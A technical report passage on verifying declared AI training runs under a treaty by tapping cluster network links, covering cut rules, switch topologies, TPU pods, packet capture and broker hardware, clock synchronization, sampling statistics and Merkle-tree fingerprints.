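To capture all traffic between servers, a verifier has to tap every network cable that leaves a server. Taps between switches are easier to install but can miss an entire training job, because operators wire AI clusters so that the GPUs that communicate most share a switch. Tapping between switches may not reduce the number of taps, since many clusters have as many links between switches as between servers and switches.

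### One unit of 32 servers

Most clusters use some form of fat tree, a network of leaf and spine switches with enough capacity at each level for all servers to send at full speed at the same time. A network with less capacity than that at its higher levels is oversubscribed.

Consider a unit of 32 servers, each with eight GPUs and a 400 Gb/s network card for each GPU. The unit has eight leaf switches with 64 ports each. Half of each switch's ports lead down to servers and half lead up to spine switches:

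32 servers × 8 cards = 256 server-to-leaf links

8 leaf switches × 32 ports = 256 leaf-to-spine links

Engineers can connect the servers to leaf switches in two ways. In a conventional layout, each leaf switch serves all the GPUs in four servers. In a rail-optimized layout, each leaf switch serves one GPU from each of the 32 servers. These GPUs have the same position, or rank, in their servers and form a "rail". NVIDIA uses the rail-optimized layout in its 32-server units. *SAKURAONE* (2025) describes a Japanese cluster that also uses it, with 16 leaf switches that each connect to all eight spine switches.

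Both layouts need the same number of cables, but different traffic reaches the spine. In the rail-optimized unit, transfers cross these links:

| Transfer | Server-to-leaf links | Leaf-to-spine links |
|---|---|---|
| Between GPUs in one server | 0 | 0 |
| Same rank, different servers | 2 | 0 |
| Different ranks, different servers, sent directly | 2 | 2 |
| Different ranks, different servers, sent over NVLink first | 2 | 0 |

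A GPU can reach only 31 of the 248 GPUs in other servers through its own leaf switch. If it communicated with all 248 equally, seven-eighths of that traffic would cross the spine. Training traffic is much less evenly spread.

### Training without the spine

*Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) calculates the traffic from training language models with 146 billion to 1 trillion parameters on up to 3,072 GPUs. Tensor parallelism produced over three-quarters of the data, all of which stayed inside the servers. The rest came from data and pipeline parallelism and stayed within the rails.

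Mixture-of-experts models do send data between rails, because a token may need a part of the model on any GPU. But a server can keep this traffic off the spine by first passing the data over NVLink to its own GPU on the destination GPU's rail, then sending it through that rail's leaf switch. NVIDIA's communication library already includes this method, called PXN. Wang and colleagues estimate that avoiding the spine makes these exchanges 8% to 11% slower.

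A proposed "rail-only" design would remove the spine and use the freed switch ports to connect more servers. Eight 64-port switches could then serve 64 servers and 512 GPUs, with no links between switches to tap. Larger rails would each have a separate fat tree. The design would cut network costs by 38% to 77%.

Even where a spine exists, a host could run an undeclared job on all 256 GPUs of a rail-optimized unit without sending traffic through the spine. Cankaya expects leaf-to-spine links to be the lowest practical place for taps within most units. Taps there could collect useful samples while the host uses its normal routing. If the host is trying to hide a job, they guarantee no more than taps around the whole unit would.

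### The cut rule

Taps capture all traffic between two groups of servers only if removing the tapped cables would leave no path between the groups, including through switches. In graph theory, such a set of cables is called a cut. A job running unseen could use no more GPUs than the largest group that would still be connected after every tapped cable was removed.

A complete cut works however the host routes its traffic, so the verifier has to check the cables but not the routing software. A cut with even one gap is much weaker. Suppose a unit has 256 links to the rest of the cluster and the verifier taps 255. The last link, at 400 Gb/s, could carry the 1.34 TB of gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 in about 27 seconds. That would slow but not prevent a training run that normally exchanges gradients every ten seconds. With a method like DiLoCo, the slowdown might be barely noticeable.

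The cut also has to include every other network the servers share. In Cankaya's example unit, the storage ports have a quarter of the capacity of the compute ports. If the verifier taps only the compute fabric, servers could exchange gradients over the storage fabric.

In a network without oversubscription, a verifier can't avoid this work by tapping a bottleneck. Any group of up to half the servers can send data to the rest at the full speed of its network cards, so any set of links that separates the group from the rest must have at least as much capacity as the group's cards combined.

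### Link counts at each level

NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives cable counts for a cluster of 2,048 servers and 16,384 GPUs. The cluster has three tiers of switches, with core switches above the spine, and 16,384 cables at each level. The table compares the options for a cluster of that size. The last row assumes the cluster is one zone of a larger site.

| Location of taps | Links to tap | Largest job that could run unseen |
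|---|---|---|
| Server to leaf | 16,384 | 8 GPUs |
| Leaf to spine, conventional layout | 16,384 | 32 GPUs |
| Leaf to spine, rail-optimized layout | 16,384 | 256 GPUs |
| Spine to core, separate spine switches for each unit | 16,384 | 256 GPUs |
| Spine to core, separate spine switches for each rail | 16,384 | 8,192 GPUs |
| Zone to zone, with 2.8-to-1 oversubscription | About 5,900 | 16,384 GPUs |

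The two spine-to-core rows differ only because of the wiring. If each unit has its own spine switches, as in Cankaya's example, all traffic between units passes through the core. But Khashab and colleagues describe three-tier networks in which the spine switches keep the rails separate and only the core connects them. A 64-port spine switch could then connect leaf switches from 32 units. GPUs of the same rank in those units could communicate without using the core, and NVLink inside each server would carry traffic between rails. A verifier who tapped only the spine-to-core links would miss a job that ran on 8,192 GPUs this way.

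That would be a serious gap, since the violations that concern Baker and colleagues involve thousands of chips. An unseen job on 256 GPUs would be far below that scale. Several such jobs working on the same model would have to exchange updates over the tapped links.

The last row uses a ratio from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), which describes a training network that spans several buildings. Each building contains several zones, and the links between zones have 1/2.8 of the capacity needed for every GPU to send at full speed. The training software keeps each copy of the model within one zone or building, so the copies exchange mainly gradients over the longer links. Taps between buildings could therefore capture evidence of a declared job spread over the whole site, but they would miss a job confined to one building, which could have tens of thousands of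 GPUs.

Tapping every server in a zone would require fewer than three times as many taps as tapping only the zone's links to other zones. The type of link may matter more than the number of taps, because server-to-leaf links are more likely than links between zones to use copper or multimode fiber.

### Flat networks with several planes

Newer clusters often have only two tiers of switches, which leaves fewer places for taps. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* describes two ways to build a network from 51.2 Tb/s switches. With one 800 Gb/s link per network card, three tiers can connect 65,536 cards. If each card's connection is instead split into eight 100 Gb/s links, each to a separate network called a plane, two tiers can connect 131,072 cards, with 256 under each leaf switch. This is because each switch then has 512 ports, the same number as NVIDIA's co-packaged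 Spectrum 6800.

The groups of GPUs that can avoid the spine are larger still. In the clusters described, each server's four cards connect to different leaf switches. If 256 four-GPU servers share the same set of leaf switches, 1,024 GPUs can work together without using the spine. McClure, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note in *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* that a single collective operation, in which a group of accelerators combines or exchanges data, will probably involve a fairly small group, generally fewer than 100 in one TPU system. Even an honest operator could therefore keep much of a job's traffic below the spine.

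Switches with twice the capacity would double the size of these groups. A 102.4 Tb/s switch could have 1,024 ports at 100 Gb/s, so each leaf switch could serve 512 cards and each group could have 2,048 GPUs. Two tiers of these switches could connect up to 524,288 GPUs.

Splitting an 800 Gb/s DR8 link into eight links, each with one 100 Gb/s lane in each direction, does not add fibers to tap, because both arrangements use 16 fibers. Splitting could also let an optical sampler that selects one fiber at a time decode what it receives. Each fiber of a single-lane link carries whole packets, while each fiber of a DR4 or DR8 link carries only part of each packet.

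A verifier has to tap the links to every plane of the network. Cisco describes a two-plane design in which a rack of 72 GPUs has 72 links at 400 Gb/s to each plane, so the verifier would have to tap all 144.

### Scattered packets and sums

When a network sends each transfer along one path, a recorder on that path can capture the whole transfer. MRC, the protocol that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters, instead typically spreads each connection's packets over 128 to 256 paths. McClure and colleagues use 100 MB as a realistic message size. At 4,096 bytes per packet, that message has about 24,400 packets, and a recorder on one of 256 equally used paths would capture about 95 of them.

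Packet spraying rules out fingerprinting a whole transfer at one tap, so the recorder would have to fingerprint individual packets. But spraying helps random sampling, because a recorder on almost any link between leaf and spine switches can capture part of many transfers. Unlike in an ordinary RDMA write, every MRC packet contains the memory address where its data belongs. If the host logged which data occupied that memory, the verifier could compare a single packet with the recomputed result.

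However, the sending card sets the path, so a host could restrict an undeclared job to certain planes or links. Spraying therefore doesn't justify leaving any of them untapped.

MRC can also use packet trimming, in which a congested switch drops a packet's data and forwards only the header. The sender then resends the packet, usually on another path. A recorder may therefore capture a header without data or two copies of the same packet, and neither would be evidence of cheating.

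InfiniBand's SHARP feature combines data inside switches. If a leaf switch adds up the gradients from 32 servers and sends only the total to the spine, a recorder above the leaf captures one sum instead of 32 contributions. An undeclared contribution from any server would change the sum, so one sample could check the work of all 32. But to explain the sum, the host would have to recompute all 32 servers' work and add the numbers in the same order as the switch, since rounding makes the result depend on the order.

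Taps between servers and leaf switches would capture the data before the switch combined it. But the verifier would not always get one GPU's gradients, because in the ring method, which Wang and colleagues describe as the default in NVIDIA's communication library, each GPU adds its values to a running total and passes that total on.

### Google's TPU pods

The chips in Google's TPU pods form a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which opposite edges connect, with no leaf or spine switches. Each chip has links to six neighbors and a built-in router that forwards traffic for other chips, so a packet captured on one link may have come from a chip far away in the pod.

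Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, describe pods of 9,216 Ironwood chips. Each pod consists of 144 cubes of 64 chips, with copper links inside the cubes. In this design, 96 fiber links leave each cube for optical circuit switches, which use movable mirrors to connect one fiber to another. To capture all traffic between cubes, a verifier could tap:

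144 cubes × 96 links = 13,824 links

That is 1.5 links per chip, compared with one per GPU in the 32-server unit. About three-quarters of the pod's chip-to-chip links are inside the cubes and still could not be tapped, but the largest job that could run unseen would have only 64 chips. The main difficulty is that the links to be tapped lack spare light.

In a TPU pod, the taps have to be on the fixed cables between each cube and the optical switches, because the switches can join cubes from anywhere in the pod. *Leaf-centric Logical Topology Design for OCS-based GPU Clusters* (2026) describes GPU clusters with optical circuit switches above the spine, where the taps would similarly have to be on the cables leaving each spine switch. In a torus with fixed wiring, a verifier could use fewer taps by placing them around larger blocks. A block of 512 chips, for example, has 384 outside links,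 or 0.75 per chip.

Taps between pods would miss much more traffic, and the gap is growing as pods get faster. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several pods of 8,960 older TPU v5p chips in more than one data center, so taps between pods would have captured traffic from that job. An Ironwood pod has about five times the peak speed of one of those pods, so a job that once needed several pods might now fit in one.

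Google Cloud says a pod of its next training chip, TPU 8t, has 9,600 chips. A new two-tier network called Virgo can connect 134,000 of these chips, or about 14 pods. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Virgo has a bisection bandwidth of up to 47 petabits per second. This is the capacity of the smallest cut that divides the network in half, equivalent to up to about 59,000 links at 800 Gb/s. The racks also connect to Jupiter, a separate Google network for storage and general computing, so tapping only Virgo would leave an untapped path between servers.

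### Checking the wiring plan

The verifier needs a list of every port on every server and switch, showing where its cable leads. In NVIDIA's 32-server design, network management equipment replaces one server. The other 31 servers use 248 of the 256 server-side leaf ports and the management equipment uses four, which leaves four unexplained. Inspectors would need to check whether those four are empty and, if so, seal them. The servers also have storage and management ports, including a LAN port that the design does not use.

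Inspectors should then confirm that all eight compute cables from each server lead to the same unit. If a server had four cables to one unit and four to another, it could pass data between the units over NVLink without using the spine. The four cables to each unit could carry 200 GB/s in each direction, enough to transfer DeepSeek-R1's gradients in about seven seconds. One miswired server could let data bypass taps on every link above the leaf switches. Scale-up cables between racks could create a similar path.

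Khashab and colleagues describe passive "shuffle boxes" that rearrange the fibers from network cards so that they lead to the right planes, which makes these connections hard to trace by eye. An inspector could open each box or send test light through it to check its wiring. Putting the taps between the card and the box would avoid the problem, because they would cover all planes however the box is wired. Optical circuit switches need a similar check. The model Google used with TPU v4 has eight spare ports for testing and repairs, which could connect equipment missing from the plan.

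Test packets can confirm much of the remaining wiring. In the MRC clusters, each packet's address lists the switches it should pass through, and the switches follow fixed forwarding tables. Server software uses this to test every link every millisecond. A verifier could send marked packets along each declared route and check that they appeared at the expected taps. This would expose missing or misconnected cables but could not rule out extra ones, so inspectors would still need to account for every port and search for hidden cables.

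The plan also has to stay current, because technicians constantly replace cables, modules and servers in a large cluster, and any of these repairs could create a path that bypasses the taps. The host could report each change, and inspectors could recheck the affected ports before the equipment returned to service. That would conflict with current practice in the MRC clusters, where operators leave links in service during repairs and the network cards start using a link again as soon as it works reliably.

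## Packet brokers, capture cards and clocks at 400 Gb/s and above

A splitter delivers only light, so other equipment has to turn it into packets, timestamp each one on arrival, and record them without losing any before a verifier can use them as evidence. Equipment sold in 2026 can do this for one fully loaded 400 Gb/s link, but doing it for every link between scalable units would take about one large server per GPU.

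### From light to disk

Circuits behind the photodiode recover the symbols' timing from the signal itself and determine each symbol's level. A decoder then aligns the lanes and corrects errors. Markers in the resulting stream show where each Ethernet frame (a packet with its Ethernet header and checksum) begins and ends. The capture card uses the checksums to find damaged frames.

The card then adds a timestamp, ideally as the start marker arrives, because later steps involve queues. It can discard frames that a filter excludes. The rest cross the server's internal bus, PCI Express (PCIe), into memory, and software writes them to solid-state drives in large blocks.

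As with RDMA, the operating system's usual packet handling is too slow to record traffic at these speeds. So are its usual file writes, which pass through an extra buffer in memory. *An RFSoC-based Backend and Timing System* (2026) describes a recorder for a balloon-borne radio telescope that bypasses both and recorded 8.2 Gb/s without loss in a bench test. Its designers also tried DPDK, a framework that bypasses the operating system completely, but did not need it at that speed. Recorders for 400 Gb/s streams, which are nearly 50 times as fast, do use DPDK.

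### Packets per second

The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes, and each frame takes up another 20 bytes' worth of time on the link for its start marker and the gap that follows. GL Communications' *Duplex 400G Wirespeed Packet Capture and Extraction Solution for High-Speed Networks* gives the resulting maximum for a 400 Gb/s link:

400 Gb/s ÷ (8 × 84 bytes) = 595 million frames per second, or one every 1.68 ns

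An RDMA packet with 4,096 bytes of data takes up about 4,180 bytes on the link, so the rate is much lower:

400 Gb/s ÷ (8 × 4,180 bytes) ≈ 12 million packets per second, or one every 84 ns

GL's capture card handles at most 246 million minimum-size frames per second, 41% of the link's maximum. That is still 20 times the rate of full-size RDMA packets. A host could try to overwhelm the card with tiny packets, but the flood would show up in port counters and need explaining.

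Small packets are also difficult for FPGAs to handle. The 400 Gb/s monitoring probe in the FETA project's *Results and deployment* processes 2,048 bits per tick of a 200 MHz clock, which gives 410 Gb/s. About three of the smallest frames can arrive during one tick, so the chip has to examine several at once. The design uses 66% of the FPGA's logic, leaving a third for other tasks such as fingerprinting.

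### The bus and the drives

A 400 Gb/s stream is 50 GB/s. A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection carries about 63 GB/s in each direction, enough for one such stream. PCIe 4.0 is half as fast, which is why the FETA probe needs two connections. An 800 Gb/s stream would need two PCIe 5.0 connections or one newer PCIe 6.0 connection.

A tapped link produces two streams, one for each direction, and a card with two ports can't necessarily capture both at full rate. GL's card has two 400 Gb/s ports but can capture only 400 Gb/s in total. DYNANIC (2026) advertises an FPGA card that runs RDMA at up to 400 Gb/s on each of two ports over a single PCIe 5.0 connection, but the connection can't carry the combined 800 Gb/s. The card's stated rate of 10 million 4 kB operations per second works out to about 328 Gb/s.

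Drives are slower than the bus, so a recorder has to write to many at once. GL's rack-mounted model records two 400 Gb/s streams to as many as 20 drives:

100 GB/s ÷ 20 drives = 5 GB/s per drive

At that rate its 240 TB fills in 40 minutes, and then new data overwrites the oldest. The recorder would overwrite every drive 36 times a day if it ran continuously at full load. Manufacturers typically rate data center drives for one to three overwrites a day over five years, so the drives would reach their rated limit in two to five months.

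Slower recorders can keep data for longer. A model from Endace (2025) writes 60 Gb/s and holds up to 3 PB, or about four and a half days of traffic. Endace also sells a 100 Gb/s version with a tenth of the storage, which would fill in about seven hours.

### Tests and vendor claims

| System | Rate | Where the data went | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GL rack-mounted recorder | 2 × 400 Gb/s, less with very small packets | Disk | Vendor's tests |
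| cPacket cStor 200S | 200 Gb/s | Disk | Outside test paid for by cPacket |
| FMADIO recorder | 200 Gb/s | Disk | Vendor claim |
| Endace's fastest recorder | 100 Gb/s | Disk | Vendor claim |
| Napatech NT400D11 card | 200 Gb/s | Server memory | Vendor claim |
| Radio astronomy FPGA link | About 362 Gb/s | Server and GPU memory | Researchers' measurement |
| FETA probe | 400 Gb/s | Tables of connections | Researchers' laboratory test |

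Tolly's *cPacket cStor® 200S Packet Capture & Analytics Observability Node* reports the outside test, in which the recorder captured every packet from two 100 Gb/s links, a total of 66.9 million per second. While it was recording, engineers found 1,000 specific packets among more than 40 billion without causing any loss. The packets averaged only about 350 bytes, so the recorder handled over five times as many per second as a 400 Gb/s stream of full-size RDMA packets would contain. For AI traffic, the byte rate is a harder requirement than the packet rate.

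GL's claims are the most relevant to a treaty and need independent testing. In the company's own tests, which ran for hours, two computers generated 800 Gb/s of traffic and a switch sent it to the recorder. For its smaller portable model, GL lists full-speed capture on one 400 Gb/s port in the specifications but rules out full speed at 200 and 400 Gb/s in the accompanying text.

FMADIO's *100% Packet Capture* and Napatech's *NT400D11 SmartNIC with Link-Capture Software* both promise no loss at 200 Gb/s. The measurement in *A 400Gbit Ethernet core enabling High Data Rate Streaming* (2024) is better evidence that a standard 400 Gb/s network card can pass nearly a full stream to a server. However, the researchers generated that stream themselves rather than capturing whatever a cluster happened to send.

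The FETA probe keeps statistics on each connection instead of storing packets. Its packet loss depends heavily on how the work is divided between software and an FPGA. In one test, software alone lost 5.17% of packets. Moving the table of connections onto the FPGA cut the loss to 89,240 packets out of 1.42 billion, or less than 0.01%. Even at that rate, if losses were random, nearly half of all fingerprints covering 10,000 packets would be missing at least one packet. A treaty recorder would therefore have to log its own losses so that the verifier did not mistake them for tampering. The version the project has so far deployed in CESNET, the Czech research network, has only two 100 Gb/s ports.

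### What a packet broker does to the evidence

Companies that monitor many links usually put a packet broker between the taps and the recorders. The broker sends each tool only the traffic that tool needs, which can conflict with preserving evidence.

| Step | What the broker does | What the verifier can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Merges traffic from several taps | Exact timing, and the source link unless the broker labels it |
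| Load balancing | Divides traffic among recorders | The order of packets on different recorders, unless they have timestamps |
| Filtering | Discards traffic that a rule excludes | Everything discarded |
| Slicing | Keeps only the start of each packet | Most or all of the data |
| Deduplication | Discards repeated copies | Proof that a packet passed two taps or that the sender resent it |
| Header changes and masking | Rewrites addresses, removes headers or blanks out data | The original bytes, and so a match with the host's fingerprint |

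Niagara Networks' *Eliminating the GPU Tax* recommends this kind of processing for AI clusters. It proposes removing duplicates, which it estimates at 20% to 40% of packets, and keeping only the headers of compute fabric traffic. That makes sense for a security team looking for intruders, but a verifier needs the duplicates to compare two taps on the same path and the payloads to check a training run.

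Load balancing degrades the capture least, but it suits AI traffic poorly. Brokers usually send all the packets of one connection to the same recorder, which works well for thousands of small connections. A training job may have a few connections that each run at close to the full speed of a link, and one of them could overload a 100 Gb/s recorder while other recorders sat idle.

Aggregation can also cause loss. Ten bursts arriving at once at 400 Gb/s each exceed the capacity of one 400 Gb/s output, even if average traffic is low. It is safest to timestamp and fingerprint each packet before it reaches a broker.

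### Brokers on sale in 2026

| Broker | Fastest ports | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Keysight Vision 400 | 16 × 400 Gb/s | 9.2 Tb/s |
| Interface Masters smart switch | 28 × 400 Gb/s | 11.2 Tb/s |
| Gigamon GigaVUE-TA400E | 32 × 400 Gb/s | 12.8 Tb/s |
| Extreme 9920 | 32 × 400 Gb/s | 12.8 Tb/s |
| Arista 7280DR3A-54 | 54 × 400 Gb/s | 21.6 Tb/s |
| Asterfusion CX864E-N | 64 × 800 Gb/s | 51.2 Tb/s |

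The figures for Arista and Asterfusion are the combined speed of the ports. Many brokers are ordinary switches with different software. Cisco uses its Nexus 9000 switches this way at up to 400 Gb/s, and Arista's *DMF Hardware Compatibility List* (2026) includes dozens of switch models. Most of the cables Arista supports for its recorders carry at most 100 Gb/s. Asterfusion (2026) lists the only 800 Gb/s hardware in the table, but its broker software's features cover ports only up to 400 Gb/s, so a buyer should check that they work at 800 Gb/s before relying on that speed.

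Brokers can forward far more traffic than they can process in detail. Keysight's *2024 Frost & Sullivan New Product Innovation Award Winner* describes deduplication and trimming for up to 400 Gb/s, less than a twentieth of the Vision 400's capacity. The Interface Masters device can track connections at 1.6 Tb/s, according to Techstrong TV's *Interface Masters Smart Switch Delivers 11.2tbps Switching and Routing* (2026). A new appliance from Niagara Networks (2026) handles 600 Gb/s. Extreme Networks' *Extreme 9920 Cloud-Native Network Visibility Platform* advertises full-speed operation for the simpler tasks of aggregation and load balancing.

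All these products appear to support only Ethernet. Niagara mentions InfiniBand as a common compute fabric but does not claim that its brokers can read it. InfiniBand capture products have existed at lower speeds. Endace (2007) sold a tap and recorder that could monitor up to 12 links, and Thomasnet's *InfiniBand Monitor accommodates 20 Gbps DDR interfaces* describes a faster successor. No similar product seems to be on sale for 400 or 800 Gb/s.

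A standard InfiniBand card would probably not work behind a tap, even though GL's capture card also supports 400 Gb/s InfiniBand. An InfiniBand port exchanges messages with its neighbor before accepting data, and a receiver behind a splitter cannot reply. The verifier would need an FPGA programmed to decode InfiniBand passively. This gap is serious because InfiniBand switches do not support port mirroring either.

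### Timestamps and clocks

A timestamp's resolution can be finer than its accuracy. GL's card records time in steps of 2 ns, but its clock agrees with the reference only to within 10 ns. FMADIO gives the same accuracy. Two recorders this accurate can show which of two packets came first if the packets arrived more than 20 ns apart. That is a quarter of the time a full-size packet takes to arrive at 400 Gb/s.

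A queue in front of the recorder would ruin this precision. Emptying a 100 MB switch buffer through a 400 Gb/s port takes 2 ms, which is 200,000 times the clock's error. FMADIO's recorders can avoid this problem by using timestamps that a broker added as packets arrived. Keysight's broker can add them on every port. Gigamon's *GigaVUE TA Series* (2026) lists synchronized timestamps only for an older model without 400 Gb/s ports.

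Most recorders set their clocks with the Precision Time Protocol (PTP) or with an electrical pulse sent once a second. In PTP, a reference clock sends a message at time t₁, which the recorder receives at t₂ by its own clock. The recorder replies at t₃, and the reference clock receives the reply at t₄. The recorder's error is:

error = ((t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)) / 2

Suppose the recorder is 100 ns ahead and messages take 500 ns each way. The first difference is 600 ns and the second is 400 ns, which correctly gives a clock error of 100 ns. The method assumes that messages take equally long in both directions, so two extra meters of fiber in one direction, which add 10 ns of delay, make the clock wrong by 5 ns.

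White Rabbit, an extension of PTP developed at CERN, keeps clocks within a nanosecond of each other. It locks them to the same frequency through the signal on the fiber, measures the remaining shifts in phase, and corrects for known differences in delay between the two directions. A verifier would rarely need such precision, since queuing delays in the network vary by much more.

Precise clocks are most useful for comparing two taps on the same path. If a packet passes one tap near the server and another near the spine, the verifier can match the two copies and calculate the travel time. If both clocks are accurate to 10 ns, the uncertainty is 20 ns, or about four meters of fiber. This is precise enough to detect an undeclared switch that adds 250 ns, which clocks accurate only to a microsecond would miss. Because queues delay some packets, the verifier should measure many and compare the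 shortest travel times.

The comparison depends on the recorders having accurate clocks. If the recorders took their time from the host's network, the host could delay PTP messages in one direction and shift a recorder's clock. Signing the messages would not prevent this, because a delayed message still has a valid signature. Giving each recorder its own atomic clock would avoid the problem, but atomic clocks drift. A rubidium clock with a frequency error of one part in 100 billion is off by 10 ns after 17 minutes. Within one site, it would be more practical for the verifier to run its own fibers from one sealed clock to every recorder.

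### How far commodity equipment goes

The case for commodity equipment is strong at the edge of a site. Cankaya estimates 600 Gb/s for a site with 200,000 GPUs, which is within the rate GL claims for one recorder. GL builds the recorder from AMD processors, NVIDIA network cards and standard drives, so a verifier could start a pilot without designing a chip.

In the compute fabric, by contrast, tapping the 256 links that leave Cankaya's example unit produces 512 streams at 400 Gb/s. At two streams per recorder, one unit would need 256 recorders and 5,120 drives. A site with 200,000 GPUs would need about 200,000 recorders, each with two 96-core processors. The recorders could use fewer drives, because links are often idle and the 768 GB of memory in GL's server could hold more than seven seconds of traffic. They would still need enough cards to receive every burst at full speed.

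Brokers would reduce the number of recorders only by discarding data. Sixteen 32-port brokers could receive all 512 streams if each port could send processed traffic while receiving from a tap. They would draw about 21 kW, based on Gigamon's maximum power figure. Cutting every packet to 128 bytes would discard almost all of the data and reduce the traffic to about 6.3 Tb/s, which eight recorders could write to disk. But there would still be about 6 billion packets per second, so at 246 million per card the unit would need at least 13 recorders.

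With Cankaya's optical switch, one recorder per unit would be enough. A 10-millisecond sample of both directions is 1 GB, which fits easily in memory, and a single drive can write the average of 20 Gb/s. The recorder would lose some time after every change of link, because its receiver has to lock onto the new signal and realign its lanes.

Leaving out the broker also removes a lot of software that someone would have to inspect. Gigamon's brokers accept remote management through a command line, a web interface and two other protocols. Asterfusion's broker is an application that runs in a container on a complete switch operating system. Some of Cubro's brokers identify which applications are in use, according to Telnet Networks' *From Vienna to CERN*. Each function gives an attacker another place to look for a flaw. Cisco lists a 2020 security advisory for a path traversal vulnerability in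 its broker software, a type of flaw that can expose files outside the intended folder.

Vendors submit these products for outside security evaluation. A report published by sec-certs covers Gigamon's brokers, and one from AISEP (2025), an Australian government program, covers Endace's recorders. Both evaluations used a standard set of requirements for network devices. Meeting those requirements helps protect a device against ordinary attackers, but it does not show that the device records every packet or that its chips contain no hidden functions.

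A flaw in a broker behind a splitter would be unlikely to disrupt the live link. NEOX Networks sells splitters with an optical isolator that stops light from the monitoring side traveling back into the link. But the broker could still drop evidence or leak copies of the host's data. A purpose-built recorder could have no remote login or web page, so inspectors would have only one FPGA design and one output cable to check.

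## Data volumes and summarizing traffic on site

Even with a recorder on every link, a verifier could not practically keep all the traffic from inside a large cluster. It has to reduce the data on site by keeping only a random sample, fingerprints, or approximate totals. Fingerprints work best for storage and edge traffic, where the host can keep the originals. On the compute fabric, samples are better evidence of what the accelerators computed. Totals require few resources and can be used to find transfers worth investigating.

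### A day of traffic

At full load, one direction of a 400 Gb/s link carries 50 GB/s:

50 GB/s × 86,400 s = 4.3 PB per day

The 256 links that leave Cankaya's example unit of 256 GPUs have a combined capacity of 204.8 Tb/s, or 2.2 exabytes (2.2 million terabytes) a day. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a 28 TB hard drive costs €500, so the drives needed to store a day of traffic at full load would cost about €40 million, over three times the price of the unit. At a tenth of full load, the drives for about three days of traffic would cost as much as the unit.

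Full-size RDMA packets arrive at about 12 million per second, or a trillion a day, so the volume depends on how much the recorder keeps for each one:

| What the recorder keeps | Volume per day, one direction at 400 Gb/s |
|---|---|
| Everything | 4.3 PB |
| First 64 bytes of each packet | 66 TB |
| A 32-byte fingerprint of each packet | 33 TB |
| A 32-byte fingerprint of every 256 packets (1 MB) | 130 GB |
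| A 32-byte fingerprint of every 24,400 packets (100 MB) | 1.4 GB |

For the whole unit, one fingerprint per packet would come to 17 PB a day, and one per megabyte to 66 TB.

Smaller packets would raise these volumes. If a host filled a link with 64-byte frames, storing one fingerprint per frame would take 1.6 PB a day. The parties could prevent this by agreeing that each fingerprint covers a set number of bytes of traffic rather than a set number of packets.

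### Random samples

The formula for spot-checking mirrored packets applies to any random sample. If an undeclared job produces one packet in 10,000, the chance that 50,000 samples include at least one of its packets is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 = 99.3%

A verifier needs about 3/p samples to catch, with 95% confidence, a job that produces a fraction p of the traffic. This number is the same for a cluster of a thousand GPUs or a million, because it doesn't depend on the total amount of traffic. But the same fraction of a larger cluster is a larger violation, so the verifier should use a smaller p for larger clusters.

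The formula assumes that samples are independent, but packets recorded together are not. Suppose the optical sampler records one link at a time for 10 milliseconds. Each recording can contain up to 240,000 packets, far more than 50,000. But if an undeclared job used one link for 37 minutes a day, which is also 0.01% of the unit's capacity, a single recording would have a 0.01% chance of catching it. The verifier should therefore count each recording as one sample, however many packets it contains. At the planned sampling rate of 0.01%, the sampler would make about 220,000 recordings a day, and about 22 of them would catch the job.

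If the verifier could recognize only one in ten of the undeclared packets it captured, the 99.3% chance of detection would fall to 39%. More checks also produce more false alarms. If compliant traffic failed a check 0.01% of the time, 50,000 checks would produce about five false alarms, and any agreed limit on errors would have to allow for them.

Samples take up a lot of space because they contain the data itself. At full load, 0.01% of the unit's traffic is about 220 TB a day. The drives for a year of samples would cost about €1.4 million, more than a tenth of the unit's price, while the drives for a month would cost about 1% of that price. A verifier would probably check samples within a few weeks and then delete them.

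### Fingerprints and the originals

Fingerprints let the verifier leave the original data with the host. This is safe only if the hash function that computes the fingerprints makes it infeasible to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

The host can afford to store all traffic at the cluster's edge. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens per second would send out about 1,260 PB a year. The drives to store this would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. The verifier would need to store another 200 PB for one fingerprint per packet, or 2 PB for one per 100 packets.

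The parties have to agree on where each fingerprinted block begins and ends. In one of Cankaya and colleagues' examples, each fingerprint covers 150 packets, each carrying one token. If the model answers one prompt with 120 tokens and the next with 70, the first fingerprint covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To reproduce that fingerprint, the host has to know that it spans both answers and supply both prompts. Larger blocks save storage but require more computation for each check. With one fingerprint a month, the verifier would have to recompute a month of work to check it.

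The host and verifier also have to agree on which bytes each fingerprint covers. Amodo Design lists four options: the entire packet as it appears on the link, the Ethernet frame, only the data inside the frame, or messages reassembled from many packets. Reassembled messages would be the easiest for the host to match with its files, but the recorder would need more complicated logic. Cankaya's working paper instead keeps the recorder simple and has the host write a manifest stating which fingerprints belong to which file. The verifier does not have to trust the manifest, because a false entry would fail when checked.

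Even without headers, an ordinary server can be a problem, because its networking software may divide the same data into packets differently each time. The host must then either store the packets as sent or use software that always divides data the same way.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree lets the verifier store one fingerprint for a large block of packets and still check a single packet. The recorder fingerprints each packet, then combines the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprints each pair. It repeats this until one fingerprint, the root, remains, which takes eight rounds of pairing for 256 packets.

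The verifier stores the root. To prove that a packet was in the block, the host supplies the packet and eight fingerprints, one from each level below the root. The verifier uses them to recompute the root and compares the result with the stored one. The eight fingerprints take 256 bytes, so the host does not have to produce the whole one-megabyte block. A tree covering one day's traffic of a trillion packets would have 40 levels, and each proof would need 1,280 bytes of fingerprints.

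This saves space for the verifier but not necessarily for the host, which must keep either the originals or the fingerprint of every packet. Cankaya also suggests that recorders sign the roots of a "Merkle mountain range", a series of Merkle trees that can grow as new data arrives. The signed roots would let the verifier detect whether the host had removed any fingerprints before passing them on.

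### When honest data does not match

Retransmissions can make an honest host fail a check. If the network drops a packet after the tap, the sender retransmits it and the recorder captures two copies. If the network drops it before the tap, the recorder captures only one. The host's stored file contains the data once in either case, so it does not show how many copies crossed the tap.

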